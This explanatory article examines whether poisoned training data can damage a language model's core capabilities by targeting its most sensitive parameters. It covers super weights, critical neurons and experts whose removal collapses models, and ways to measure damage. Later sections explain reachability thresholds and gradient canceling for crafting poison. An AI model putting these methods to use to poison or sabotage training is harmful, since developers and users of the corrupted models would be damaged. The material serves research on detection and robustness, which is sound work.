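# Using parameter sensitivity to craft training data that damages a model's core capabilities, and how such poisoning is detected

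## What is data poisoning, and what would it mean to damage a model's core capabilities?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves worse or differently. The first known attack, in 2006, misled a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. An attack on a spam filter followed in 2008. Data poisoning has become a more pressing concern with large language models, because their developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

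A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some parameters matter far more than others. This raises the possibility of an unusual kind of data poisoning, in which someone designs training data to disturb the parameters a model depends on most, making it worse at nearly everything. Whether this could work depends partly on how a piece of text changes a model's parameters during training.

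### How a sample moves a parameter

The standard training method is gradient descent. For each training sample the computer calculates a loss, which is high when the model fits the sample badly. For a language model, that happens when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The computer then calculates the gradient, which lists for every parameter how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. It averages the gradients over a batch of B samples and shifts all the parameters a small distance the opposite way:

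w_new = w_old − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, w_old)

Here w is the parameters, zᵢ is the i-th sample, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Practical training software rescales these steps in various ways, but a poisoned sample can still influence the model only by adding its own term to sums like this one.

How much a training example changes a model depends on what the model already predicts. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reason from a simple classifier in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. The classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1+e^−s), that the review is positive. For a review labeled "positive" in which a word occurs x times, the gradient for that word's weight is −x/(1+e^s). If the word occurs once and the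 classifier already gives the label a 95% probability (s = 3), the gradient is about −0.05. If the classifier gives the label only a 12% probability (s = −2), the gradient is about −0.88, and the review moves the weight almost nineteen times as far.

Over a long training run, parameters settle roughly where the average gradient over all the data is zero, so a parameter stays at a harmful value only if the gradients from the poisoned samples keep offsetting those from the clean ones.

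Language models go through this process in stages that differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developers then trained the models on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on 50 or 100 billion more to teach them to handle long documents. Fine-tuning, which later turns a text predictor into an assistant or a specialist, needs far less data. For one comparison in *It's All Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small models on 99,679 conversations and 39,852 exam-style questions, about 100 million tokens, which added roughly 0.2% to the computation used for pretraining.

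Pretraining and fine-tuning data also come from different suppliers. Pretraining text comes from the open web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, though researchers have studied the feasibility of attacks by that route much less. Wan and colleagues add users and volunteers to the list of suppliers. OpenAI used prompts submitted by users for its early assistants, and a single Google model was trained on more than a thousand open datasets built by volunteers.

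### Availability poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues classify data poisoning by what the attacker wants. Availability poisoning, which many papers call indiscriminate poisoning, lowers a model's overall performance. For example, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added 3% poisoned data to the training set of a simple spam filter, raising its error rate from 3% to 24%.

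Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a real incident in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service then misclassified that family. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the original 2017 demonstration, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) still groups poisoning attacks by the same three aims.

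Only availability poisoning is meant to damage core capabilities, the abilities that most uses of a model depend on, such as fluent language, reasoning and recall. A backdoor can be dangerous without affecting them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model during pretraining, and it survived clean fine-tuning. The poisoned models still averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Even the backdoor that Souly and colleagues call a denial-of-service attack makes a model produce gibberish only after the trigger appears, and the model writes normally otherwise.

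Most research on language models concerns this covert kind of attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists normal performance on clean inputs among the measures of a successful attack, whereas an availability attacker wants to degrade that performance. NIST's index classifies data poisoning of generative AI under availability violations, but the passage on such poisoning describes backdoors and targeted attacks and gives no case of general degradation. Figures from backdoor research therefore cannot be assumed to apply to attacks that aim for general damage. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a campaign whose organisers openly want to harm AI models, but their stated aim is not evidence that the campaign works.

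### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is the most direct measure. It expresses how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10; at one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. Evaluators usually compute it on ordinary human text that they kept out of training. Souly and colleagues used it differently, on text that their models had generated, as a gauge of gibberish. They treated a rise of more than 50 as noticeable degradation, and their successful attacks produced rises above 200.

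Perplexity averages over every word in a text, including many that are easy to predict, so a model could lose much of its arithmetic ability while its perplexity barely changed. Broad benchmarks can reveal such losses. Ettinger and colleagues group theirs into mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat. A drop in one group suggests a local loss, while damage to core capabilities should lower scores in several groups at once, even when the prompts contain no trigger.

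Benchmark scores can hide damage or suggest damage that isn't there. If the undamaged model already guesses at random on a test, the test cannot show a decline. This was true of WinoGrande, one of the five tests Hu and colleagues used. A low score may also have a cause other than lost ability. The two small models in *It's All Training* could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until their developers fine-tuned them on the format. Ettinger and colleagues warn that small differences between small models are hard to tell from noise. A sound comparison requires a model trained identically on clean data, ideally over several runs with different random starting points. Experimenters can train such a model, but a developer who has just finished one very expensive run usually doesn't have one.

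Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance metrics, because the drop is large. A developer who sees a broken model will not release it, so the attack is a poor way to harm users. It could still waste the developer's money. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, worth about $2.75 million at rental prices, before its final evaluation. A mild degradation could also go unnoticed because it is too small to distinguish from noise, yet still affect every use of the model.

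### What the attacker knows and controls

In the NIST scheme, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. They commonly build their poison on a surrogate model they can inspect and rely on the effect transferring to the target.

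Published experiments differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows and can do, so a reader has to check the assumptions behind each result. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure, reasoning that a defence should hold against the best-informed opponent. Hu and colleagues' attacker could only place documents at random in the corpus, up to 0.1% of it. Fendley and colleagues found that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the attacker test the attack in advance.

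Poisoning that targets particular parameters requires more knowledge of the model than most poisoning does. Parameter sensitivity, meaning how much slightly altering or removing a parameter changes the loss, is specific to one set of trained weights. An attacker poisoning the fine-tuning of an openly released model can download and examine the weights. In pretraining, the weights do not exist yet when the attacker writes the poison, and a new run from a different random start may not put the same function in the same parameters. The attacker would have to rely on regularities that hold across models, or on a surrogate model.

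Attackers also differ in how much control they have over the training data. Some can only add samples to a collection that others assemble, some can edit samples already in it, and some supply an entire fine-tuning set. If the samples have labels, it also matters whether the attacker can falsify them. Wan and colleagues distinguish dirty-label poison, which can pair any input with any output, from clean-label poison, whose outputs must be correct and which can therefore pass a human check. This distinction means little in pretraining, where the label is the next word of the text. An attacker could also harm a model by deleting data, but Fendley and colleagues found hardly any work on this.

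### How much poison

Papers state the amount of poison in two easily confused ways. The poisoning ratio, ε, is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of *clean* ones. The share, λ, is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total, so λ = ε/(1+ε). The two are nearly equal for small amounts of poison but differ widely for large ones. Three poisoned samples per 100 clean ones give ε = 0.03 and λ ≈ 0.029, equal numbers give ε = 1 and λ = 0.5, and four poisoned samples per clean one give ε = 4 and λ = 0.8. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) remark in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that some attacks need an ε above 100%, meaning more poisoned samples than clean ones, to do noticeable harm. An attacker who supplies a whole fine-tuning set has a λ of 1 for that stage.

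The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. In a fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens, the same amount of text would be 0.42%.

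The fact that 250 documents can plant a trigger doesn't show that 250 could also damage a model in general. Clean data contains no examples of the trigger, so it doesn't counteract what the poison teaches the model to do when the trigger appears. An attack on general ability has to overcome the clean data, all of which trains the model to write and reason properly, so the poisoned share of the data is likely to matter much more than the number of poisoned documents. Results on small image classifiers fit this expectation. With ε = 0.03, the attacks that Lu and colleagues took as their starting point lowered one network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.11 points and another's on small photographs by 5.54 points.

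### The chain that the idea needs

Poisoning through sensitive parameters can damage a model's core capabilities only if three conditions hold. The model must depend on some parameters much more than on others, training data must be able to move those parameters in a harmful direction, and the poison must survive both data filtering and any later training.

Damaging a model's parameters through its training data already looks difficult. Lu and colleagues compared poisoned data with parameter corruption, in which an attacker overwrites the weights directly. On handwritten digits, 3% poison shifted the weights of a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) by 0.74 of their original size and reduced its accuracy by 1.11 points. Direct changes of at most 0.5 reduced accuracy by 24.78 points, and changes of at most 1 reduced it by 86.15. The poison moved the weights further than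 the smaller direct change but did less than a twentieth of the harm. An attacker who can edit the weights can therefore easily find values that ruin the model, but training on the poisoned data produced weights that were almost harmless. Lu and colleagues set out to learn whether the attack was badly optimised or no data at that ratio could have done much more damage.

To do lasting damage, poisoned data has to get past filters, and its effects have to survive later training. Filters do miss some of it. Koh and colleagues got their poisoned emails past several kinds of anomaly detector, and Vassilev and colleagues say that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. Later training is perhaps the greater obstacle. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text. In federated learning, where many participants train one model jointly,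 Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors last longer when the attacker puts them in the parameters the model uses least. An attack on core capabilities would instead have to target heavily used parameters, which ordinary data is most likely to keep correcting.

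## Which parameters does a model depend on most, and how is that measured?

Calculus gives an estimate of a parameter's sensitivity. Write θ for the model's parameters, δ for a list of changes to them, and L for the average loss:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The term gᵀδ multiplies each parameter's change by that parameter's gradient and sums the results. H, the Hessian, is a square matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves as each parameter changes alone, and its other entries measure how changing one parameter affects the gradient of another.

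The gradient term is large in an untrained model, but training brings it close to zero. Moving a parameter in either direction then raises the loss, and the curvature determines how fast. The gradient term is still somewhat useful because large models never quite reach a minimum, and the gradient on a single text is not zero even when the average is.

Suppose a trained model has two parameters, and the loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along them, with no interaction between them. Moving the first parameter by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the first change multiplies perplexity by 1.65 and the second by 1.005.

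Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero, which changes it by its own value. If the first parameter is 0.1 and the second is 3, deleting the first raises the loss by 0.5 and deleting the second raises it by ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5, so the second now looks more important. Any list of a model's most important parameters therefore depends on the kind of change being considered.

### Random damage and chosen damage

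The expansion also explains why a network can tolerate one disturbance but collapse under another of the same size. A random change to k parameters is almost at right angles to the gradient, so to first order it typically raises the loss only about 1/√k as much as the worst change of the same size, or a thousandth as much for a million parameters.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how sensitive an image classifier is to parameter corruption, or small changes to its parameters, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*. They let every parameter shift by at most 0.001. The most harmful shift they could estimate from the gradient cut accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, from 72.5% to 22.2%. A random shift of the same size made no measurable difference. Lu and colleagues later compared parameter corruption with data poisoning.

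A chosen change to only 100 parameters, each moved by up to 1, cut the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0.1% and a translation model's score to zero. Random changes within the same limits barely affected the translation model and did not affect the classifier. However, a chosen 100-parameter change did not harm the same classifier design when it was trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 image set, or a small language model of an older type. Sun and colleagues found that normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through a network, were the most sensitive component in both the classifier and the translation model. They suggest that a slight scaling error in these layers spreads through everything after them.

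### Ways to rank parameters

The most direct way to measure how much a model depends on a parameter is to delete it and see how much the loss rises. Testing every parameter this way in a model with 7 billion of them takes 7 billion evaluations. The full Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore rely on scores that take less computation. Many of these come from pruning, the practice of deleting a model's least useful weights to make it smaller.

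| Measure | What it scores | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The size of the weight | Almost none | How the model uses the weight |
| Magnitude × activation | The weight's size times the strength of the signal reaching it | A few runs of the model | The effect on the loss |
| Gradient × weight | The estimated effect of deleting the weight | A gradient calculation on sample text | Curvature and joint effects |
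| Fisher information | The average squared gradient | A separate gradient for each of many samples | Interactions and large changes |
| Activation spikes | Abnormally large signals inside the model | As little as one run | Important weights that cause no spike |
| Removal test | The actual rise in loss | One evaluation per candidate | Combinations that nobody tests |

Multiplying a parameter's gradient by its value estimates the result of the removal test. Deleting parameter θᵢ changes it by −θᵢ, so to first order the loss changes by about −gᵢθᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, show that the same product measures how the loss responds to a percentage change in the parameter. In a trained model, positive and negative gradients nearly cancel, which pushes the score toward zero. Zhang,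 Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, avoid this by adding up absolute values while they train the model further on text in six languages.

Fisher information deals with the same problem by squaring. For parameter θᵢ it is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ ln p(x | θ) / ∂θᵢ)²]

where p(x | θ) is the probability the model gives to a sample x, and E is the average over samples drawn from the model's own predictions. Take a model with a single parameter that predicts heads with probability p = 1/(1+e^−θ), fitted to a fair coin. At p = 0.5 the gradient of the log-likelihood is +0.5 for every head and −0.5 for every tail. The average is zero, as if the parameter didn't matter. The average square is 0.25, and this is exactly the curvature of the loss. The match holds in general when a model's probabilities agree with the data, so squared gradients can stand in for the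 diagonal of H, which is much harder to compute. Researchers often average over real training data instead, which makes the match only approximate. Some methods of continual learning use importance scores of this kind to hold valuable parameters in place.

Experiments that delete weights show how much the choice of measure matters. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, found that magnitude times activation is clearly better than magnitude alone at identifying which weights a model can spare. Datta and colleagues deleted the 1,500 or so top-ranked weights, about one in every two million, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. When they ranked the weights by gradient times weight, scores on most of their coding, mathematics and common-sense tests fell nearly to zero. Deleting the same number ranked by magnitude or gradient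 alone did much less damage. Some of the damaged models repeated one word endlessly, while others wrote fluent but wrong reasoning, such as splitting $20 among three siblings when there were four.

### Super weights

A language model passes a signal for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part spreads the signal over many internal units, then compresses it through a matrix called the down-projection. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports single weights in this matrix whose deletion wrecks the model.

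In Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, deleting one super weight raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70% to 35%, close to guessing on several of them. When Yu and colleagues instead kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one point. Most of the models they examined have at most three super weights, and none has more than six.

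The super weight amplifies a fairly large signal into an enormous one, which stays the same size through the remaining layers whatever the prompt. Deleting the weight shrinks this signal by 75%. Restoring the signal while leaving the weight at zero recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must matter in other ways too. Deleting it also makes the model favor common words and punctuation over meaningful words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability, but without the super weight its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

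*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the deletion on five models for which Yu and colleagues had published the weight positions, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights raised the perplexity of OLMo-1B, a fully open model with about 1.3 billion parameters, from 13.09 to 47,951. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, and in two other models perplexity grew too large for the computer to represent. The dependence is also stable across inputs. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest internal spikes on all 1,000 text samples.

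Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in five further models and saw no effect. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, had a perplexity of 11.96 before and after. They conclude that deleting super weights does not always cause collapse. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they searched these five models by magnitude only, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that large weights are usually dispensable. The experiment shows that magnitude is a poor way to find critical weights. It is unknown whether a search for activation spikes would have found super weights in these models.

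### Fragile groups

Tests on whole neurons, the individual units of a network, suggest that at least some of the "unaffected" models are fragile after all. Switching off one neuron zeroes thousands of weights together. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest sets of neurons that a model cannot do without. They tested 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and switching off 3 to 45 neurons was enough to break each one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which the magnitude-based deletion had not harmed, switching off 11 neurons raised perplexity from 12 to 401.

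The damage was usually far worse. Removing three neurons from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. A model that guessed evenly among 100,000 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000, so a much higher figure means that the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The paper's abstract reports a similar rise, of 20 orders of magnitude, for a model with 72 billion parameters, but the results list that model's perplexity as about 22,000. Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics and instruction following.

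Switching off all four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raised its perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million. Switching off any one of them left perplexity below 18.5, and switching off any three left it below 25.

Deleting the four neurons together raised the average loss by 11.4, which no score based on the quadratic expansion could have predicted. Deleting them separately raises it by 0.031, 0.021, 0.027 and 0.011. At a minimum of the loss, the square root of the quadratic estimate obeys the triangle inequality, so the estimated increase for the joint deletion can be at most the square of the summed square roots, or 0.35. The expansion describes small changes well, but deleting a group of weights is a large change that can make a network fail abruptly. A parameter can also look unimportant on its own because others compensate for its removal.

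In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Such a model can depend heavily on a handful of experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its average score on five hard benchmarks fell from 75.6 to 1.8. Removing 10 randomly chosen experts instead left the average at 75.5.

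Perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so a developer watching nothing else would barely have noticed the damage. These benchmarks require long chains of reasoning, where small errors probably accumulate. OLMo-7B showed the opposite mismatch. Removing its super weights raised perplexity above 42,000, yet it still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Such questions require much less of a model than writing a sentence does, because it only has to pick the likeliest of the four given answers.

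Single weights seem to matter less in mixture-of-experts models. Wesel (2025), in the Ceramic AI blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched several of them for super weights. All had activation spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE lost its ability to write coherently when he zeroed the suspected weights. Its critical weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suggests that most training schemes push the router to spread work evenly across experts within small batches, which keeps any one weight from becoming indispensable, while Qwen3's scheme allows more specialisation. He did not test this explanation, which would require expensive training runs.

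### Regions that carry language

Super weights and critical neurons might come from how models scale signals and have little to do with language. Zhang and colleagues looked for parameters that matter across languages. They ranked the weights of two LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and deleted the top 3% in each matrix. Perplexity rose above 40,000 in all 11 languages in their main comparison. One model's perplexity on Arabic rose from 6.8 to 127,208, compared with 7.9 after the same number of weights were deleted at random. Deleting the lowest-ranked 3% had almost no effect.

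The region overlaps with the extreme cases. Resetting one parameter in a normalisation layer of the 13-billion-parameter model raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the deletion but spared the dimensions that contain such outliers, and found that the rest of the region was critical too. They also found smaller regions tied to particular languages. Deleting a region they had located using Russian text hurt performance mainly in Russian and the closely related Ukrainian. Some concentrated damage is therefore local and would not count as damage to core capabilities.

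Different methods locate the most important parameters in different parts of the network. Super weights mostly lie in early layers. Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in both the first and the last layers, largely in the down-projection. The weights that Datta and colleagues selected were mostly in the last layers. The results differ partly because some groups deleted single weights and others whole neurons, and because some scored the model on general text and others on particular tasks.

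### Bit errors

Engineers test how random damage to the weights affects a model by simulating hardware faults. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and radiation or ageing chips occasionally flip one, so the tests flip bits at random at a fixed rate. *SANAI* (2026) proposes a way to build error correction into the weights. In its tests, unprotected language models collapsed at every error rate from 1% upwards. Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters reached the experiment's perplexity ceiling of one million, and larger ones had perplexities between 100 and 100,000. With error correction, perplexity stayed at its normal level up to an error rate of 6%.

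These collapses are compatible with the finding that networks tolerate random changes, because a bit flip can change a weight far more than the random changes in that test did. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the leading bit of the exponent multiplies or divides a weight by 65,536, whereas Sun, Zhang and colleagues moved each weight by a thousandth. An error rate of 1% per bit would also alter about 15% of all 16-bit weights, so the collapses are weak evidence about whether importance is concentrated in a few weights.

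The damage from rarer errors depends on where they occur and what the model is doing. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that resilience varies with the task, which makes it hard to apply results from one workload to another. For the same reason, *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) sets up error injections into separate components of reasoning and coding models.

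### From fragile weights to poisoned data

Almost all of these experiments edit the weights directly. They show that harmful weight settings lie close to those of a working model, and that someone with access to the weights can find them. What an attacker learned from an open model's weights would also stay valid during fine-tuning, since Yu and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues all found the critical components in the same places afterwards. For an attack on pretraining, the down-projection is a likely location for these components in many models, but their exact positions vary by model.

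Even after a sensitive parameter has been located, it can be hard to move with training data. In the earlier model with curvatures of 100 and 1, suppose poisoned samples exert a force of 1 on each parameter, where force is their average gradient multiplied by the poisoning ratio. Clean samples exert an opposing force equal to the curvature times the distance moved, so the first parameter settles after moving 0.01 and the second after moving 1. Loss on clean data rises by 0.005 from the first movement and by 0.5 from the second, the reverse of what happened when both parameters moved by 0.1.

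To do equal damage through the first parameter, the poison's gradient would have to be ten times as large. It might be, because gradients tend to be larger where Fisher information is high. A Fisher information of 100 means a typical single-sample gradient of 10, against 1 for the other parameter. This tenfold difference exactly offsets the stronger pull of the clean data, so in this simplified setting a parameter's importance neither helps nor hinders the attacker. Real networks can favour the attacker, because a fine-tuning stage may contain no clean data to counteract the poison, and a joint shift in several parameters could cross a threshold like the one Qin and colleagues found. Importance can also make a parameter harder to train usefully, as Subramanian and colleagues saw when they trained super weights alone.

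Concentrated damage may also be easy to undo. Zhang and colleagues deleted the top 1% of weights in the smaller LLaMA-2 model, which raised its perplexity on Chinese text to 255 million. After they resumed training on 2,000 Chinese samples, perplexity was back to 6.05. English perplexity also recovered, from 4.2 million to 14.4, although the model had seen no new English text. When they held the deleted weights at zero and trained only the rest of the network, Chinese perplexity was still 674 after 2,000 samples and English was above 150,000. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post about OLMo-1B, reports that training a small patch to a single row of weights, with the super weight still deleted, recovered about 93% of the lost performance without recreating the original weight.

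## Can training data drive a model to a chosen damaged state?

An attacker who cannot edit a model's weights has to make training settle at the damaged state, which requires the average gradient there to be zero. Lu and colleagues built a theory of poisoning on this requirement. They pick a set of damaged parameters, w, as the target and work out whether any poisoned data could make the average gradient at w vanish. If some could, they call w reachable. The condition is

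g(μ) + ε · g(ν) = 0

where μ is the clean data, ν is the poisoned data, g(μ) and g(ν) are the average gradients of the loss over each of them at w, and ε is the poisoning ratio. Choosing the target fixes g(μ), so the poisoned samples need an average gradient of exactly −g(μ)/ε. At a ratio of 0.03, that is 33 times as large as the clean average and points the opposite way.

The most damaged states are probably the hardest to reach. Koh and colleagues argue that a little poison is unlikely to move a model to parameters with a high loss on the clean data, because other parameters would probably fit the mixture of clean and poisoned data better, and training would find those instead. An attacker who supplies the whole fine-tuning set doesn't have to cancel a gradient from clean data, but still can't reach target parameters at which no possible data has an average gradient of zero.

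With clean data present, the outcome depends on how large a gradient a single sample can produce, and that depends on the loss function.

### Least squares and logistic regression

Least-squares regression fits a line by minimising half the squared error, ½(y − wx)², whose gradient is (wx − y)x. Suppose every clean point has x = 1 and y = 1, so clean training gives w = 1, and the attacker wants w = −1. At w = −1, each clean point has a gradient of −2, and a poisoned point at x = 1 has a gradient of −1 − y. If ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, the gradients cancel when y = −1 − 2/ε. The attacker therefore needs y to be about −68 at a ratio of 0.03, and −2,001 at a ratio of 0.001.

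Any ratio above zero is therefore enough if the attacker can use extreme enough values. Lu and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data, where training reached the target at every ratio they tried. The poisoned points lay farther from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

Logistic regression, the simple classifier used in the earlier word-weight example, behaves differently. If each input x has a label y of +1 or −1, and x̃ = yx, the score t = w·x̃ is positive when the model classifies the sample correctly. The loss is ln(1 + e^−t), and its gradient with respect to w is −x̃/(1 + e^t).

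An attacker can try to increase a poisoned sample's gradient by moving the sample farther out. But the samples that hold a model at w are ones that w classifies correctly, and moving them outwards makes w fit them better still. The denominator then grows exponentially while the numerator grows only in proportion to the distance. Multiplying the gradient by w gives −t/(1 + e^t), which never falls below −0.278, a value it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. Since the clean and poisoned gradients have to cancel along the direction of w as well as every other direction, the attacker needs a ratio of at least

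τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.278, 0)

where ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ multiplies each parameter by its clean gradient and adds up the results. Below τ, no poisoned data of any kind can produce the target. If inputs can take any value, a ratio of τ is also enough, except that when τ is zero the attacker generally still needs some poison, however little. Computing τ requires no training.

When ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is positive, training on the clean data would shrink the weights, so the poison has to counteract this. When it is negative, the clean data would make the weights larger, and any amount of poison is enough. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three clean points. Doubling the weights learned from these points makes the model more confident without changing its predictions, but requires about two poisoned points for every three clean ones. Halving the weights also leaves the predictions unchanged, but τ is then zero.

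They also tested the threshold on 200 clean points that logistic regression can classify perfectly. Their targets misclassified every point. Poisoning reduced the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0% when the ratio was at least τ, but not when it was lower.

### A worked example

Suppose that every clean point has x̃ = 1 and the attacker's target is w = −0.1, which misclassifies all of them.

The clean gradient at the target is −1/(1 + e^−0.1) = −0.525. Multiplying by w gives 0.0525, so τ = 0.0525/0.278 ≈ 0.19. The most effective poisoned points have a score of 1.28, so x̃ = 1.28/(−0.1) = −12.8. Each has a gradient of 2.78, and 0.19 × 2.78 ≈ 0.53, which cancels the clean gradient up to rounding. For 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs 189 poisoned ones. The loss has only one minimum, so training ends at w = −0.1.

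If the developer rejects any input outside the range from −1 to 1, the strongest remaining poison is at x̃ = −1, where the gradient is 1/(1 + e^0.1) = 0.475. The attacker then needs 0.525/0.475 ≈ 1.11 times as much poison as clean data.

The range check matters even more for a less extreme target. Setting w to −0.01 also misclassifies every clean point, but with less confidence. Without the check, a ratio of 0.018 is enough, or about 2% poison, using points near −128. With the check, the ratio rises to 1.01, and no negative w is reachable at a ratio of 1 or less, so the attacker must supply a majority of the data.

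Limiting the range of the data also makes least squares harder to poison. In the regression example, the attacker needs eight poisoned points for every clean one if x and y must both lie between −1 and 1.

These examples have a single input, but an image has thousands. An attacker can make small changes to many pixels at once, so a range check may help much less than it does here.

### Gradient canceling

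To find poisoned samples for a given target, Lu and colleagues use a method they call gradient canceling. It searches for the samples that minimise

½ ‖g(μ) + ε · g(ν)‖²

which is half the squared length of the gradient left over at the target. If the search brings this to zero, the target is reachable. If the ratio is below τ, the leftover gradient levels off above zero, and the experiments on handwritten digits showed this happening.

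Fixing the target in advance makes the problem manageable because the attacker no longer has to predict how retraining will respond to every change in the poison. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for simple classifiers. On their spam data, it took 27 seconds to find poison that raised the error rate to 17%, while their attack without a fixed target took 286 minutes. They also proved that, for some two-class classifiers, the poison can consist of copies of two distinct points without becoming less effective, although the attacker still needs the same number of samples.

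Koh and colleagues made their targets by training on the clean data plus some deliberately mislabeled examples. Lu and colleagues used a much more harmful kind of target. For w, they used a trained network whose weights they had damaged directly with the parameter corruption method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues. They then took ordinary training images and altered the pixels, but not the labels, to shrink the leftover gradient. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on both the clean and poisoned images.

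This is the closest published link between damage to a model's parameters and training data that reproduces that damage. The corruption could change the whole network, with a limit on the total size of the change, so this work doesn't test poisoning through the most sensitive parameters.

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs, and the ResNets are standard image networks with 18 and 34 layers.

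| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Direct corruption | Poison, ε = 0.03 | Poison, ε = 0.1 | Poison, ε = 1 | τ | Poison, ε = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 1.15 | 69.66 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 0.98 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 1.29 | 19.98 |
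| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 1.08 | 22.79 |

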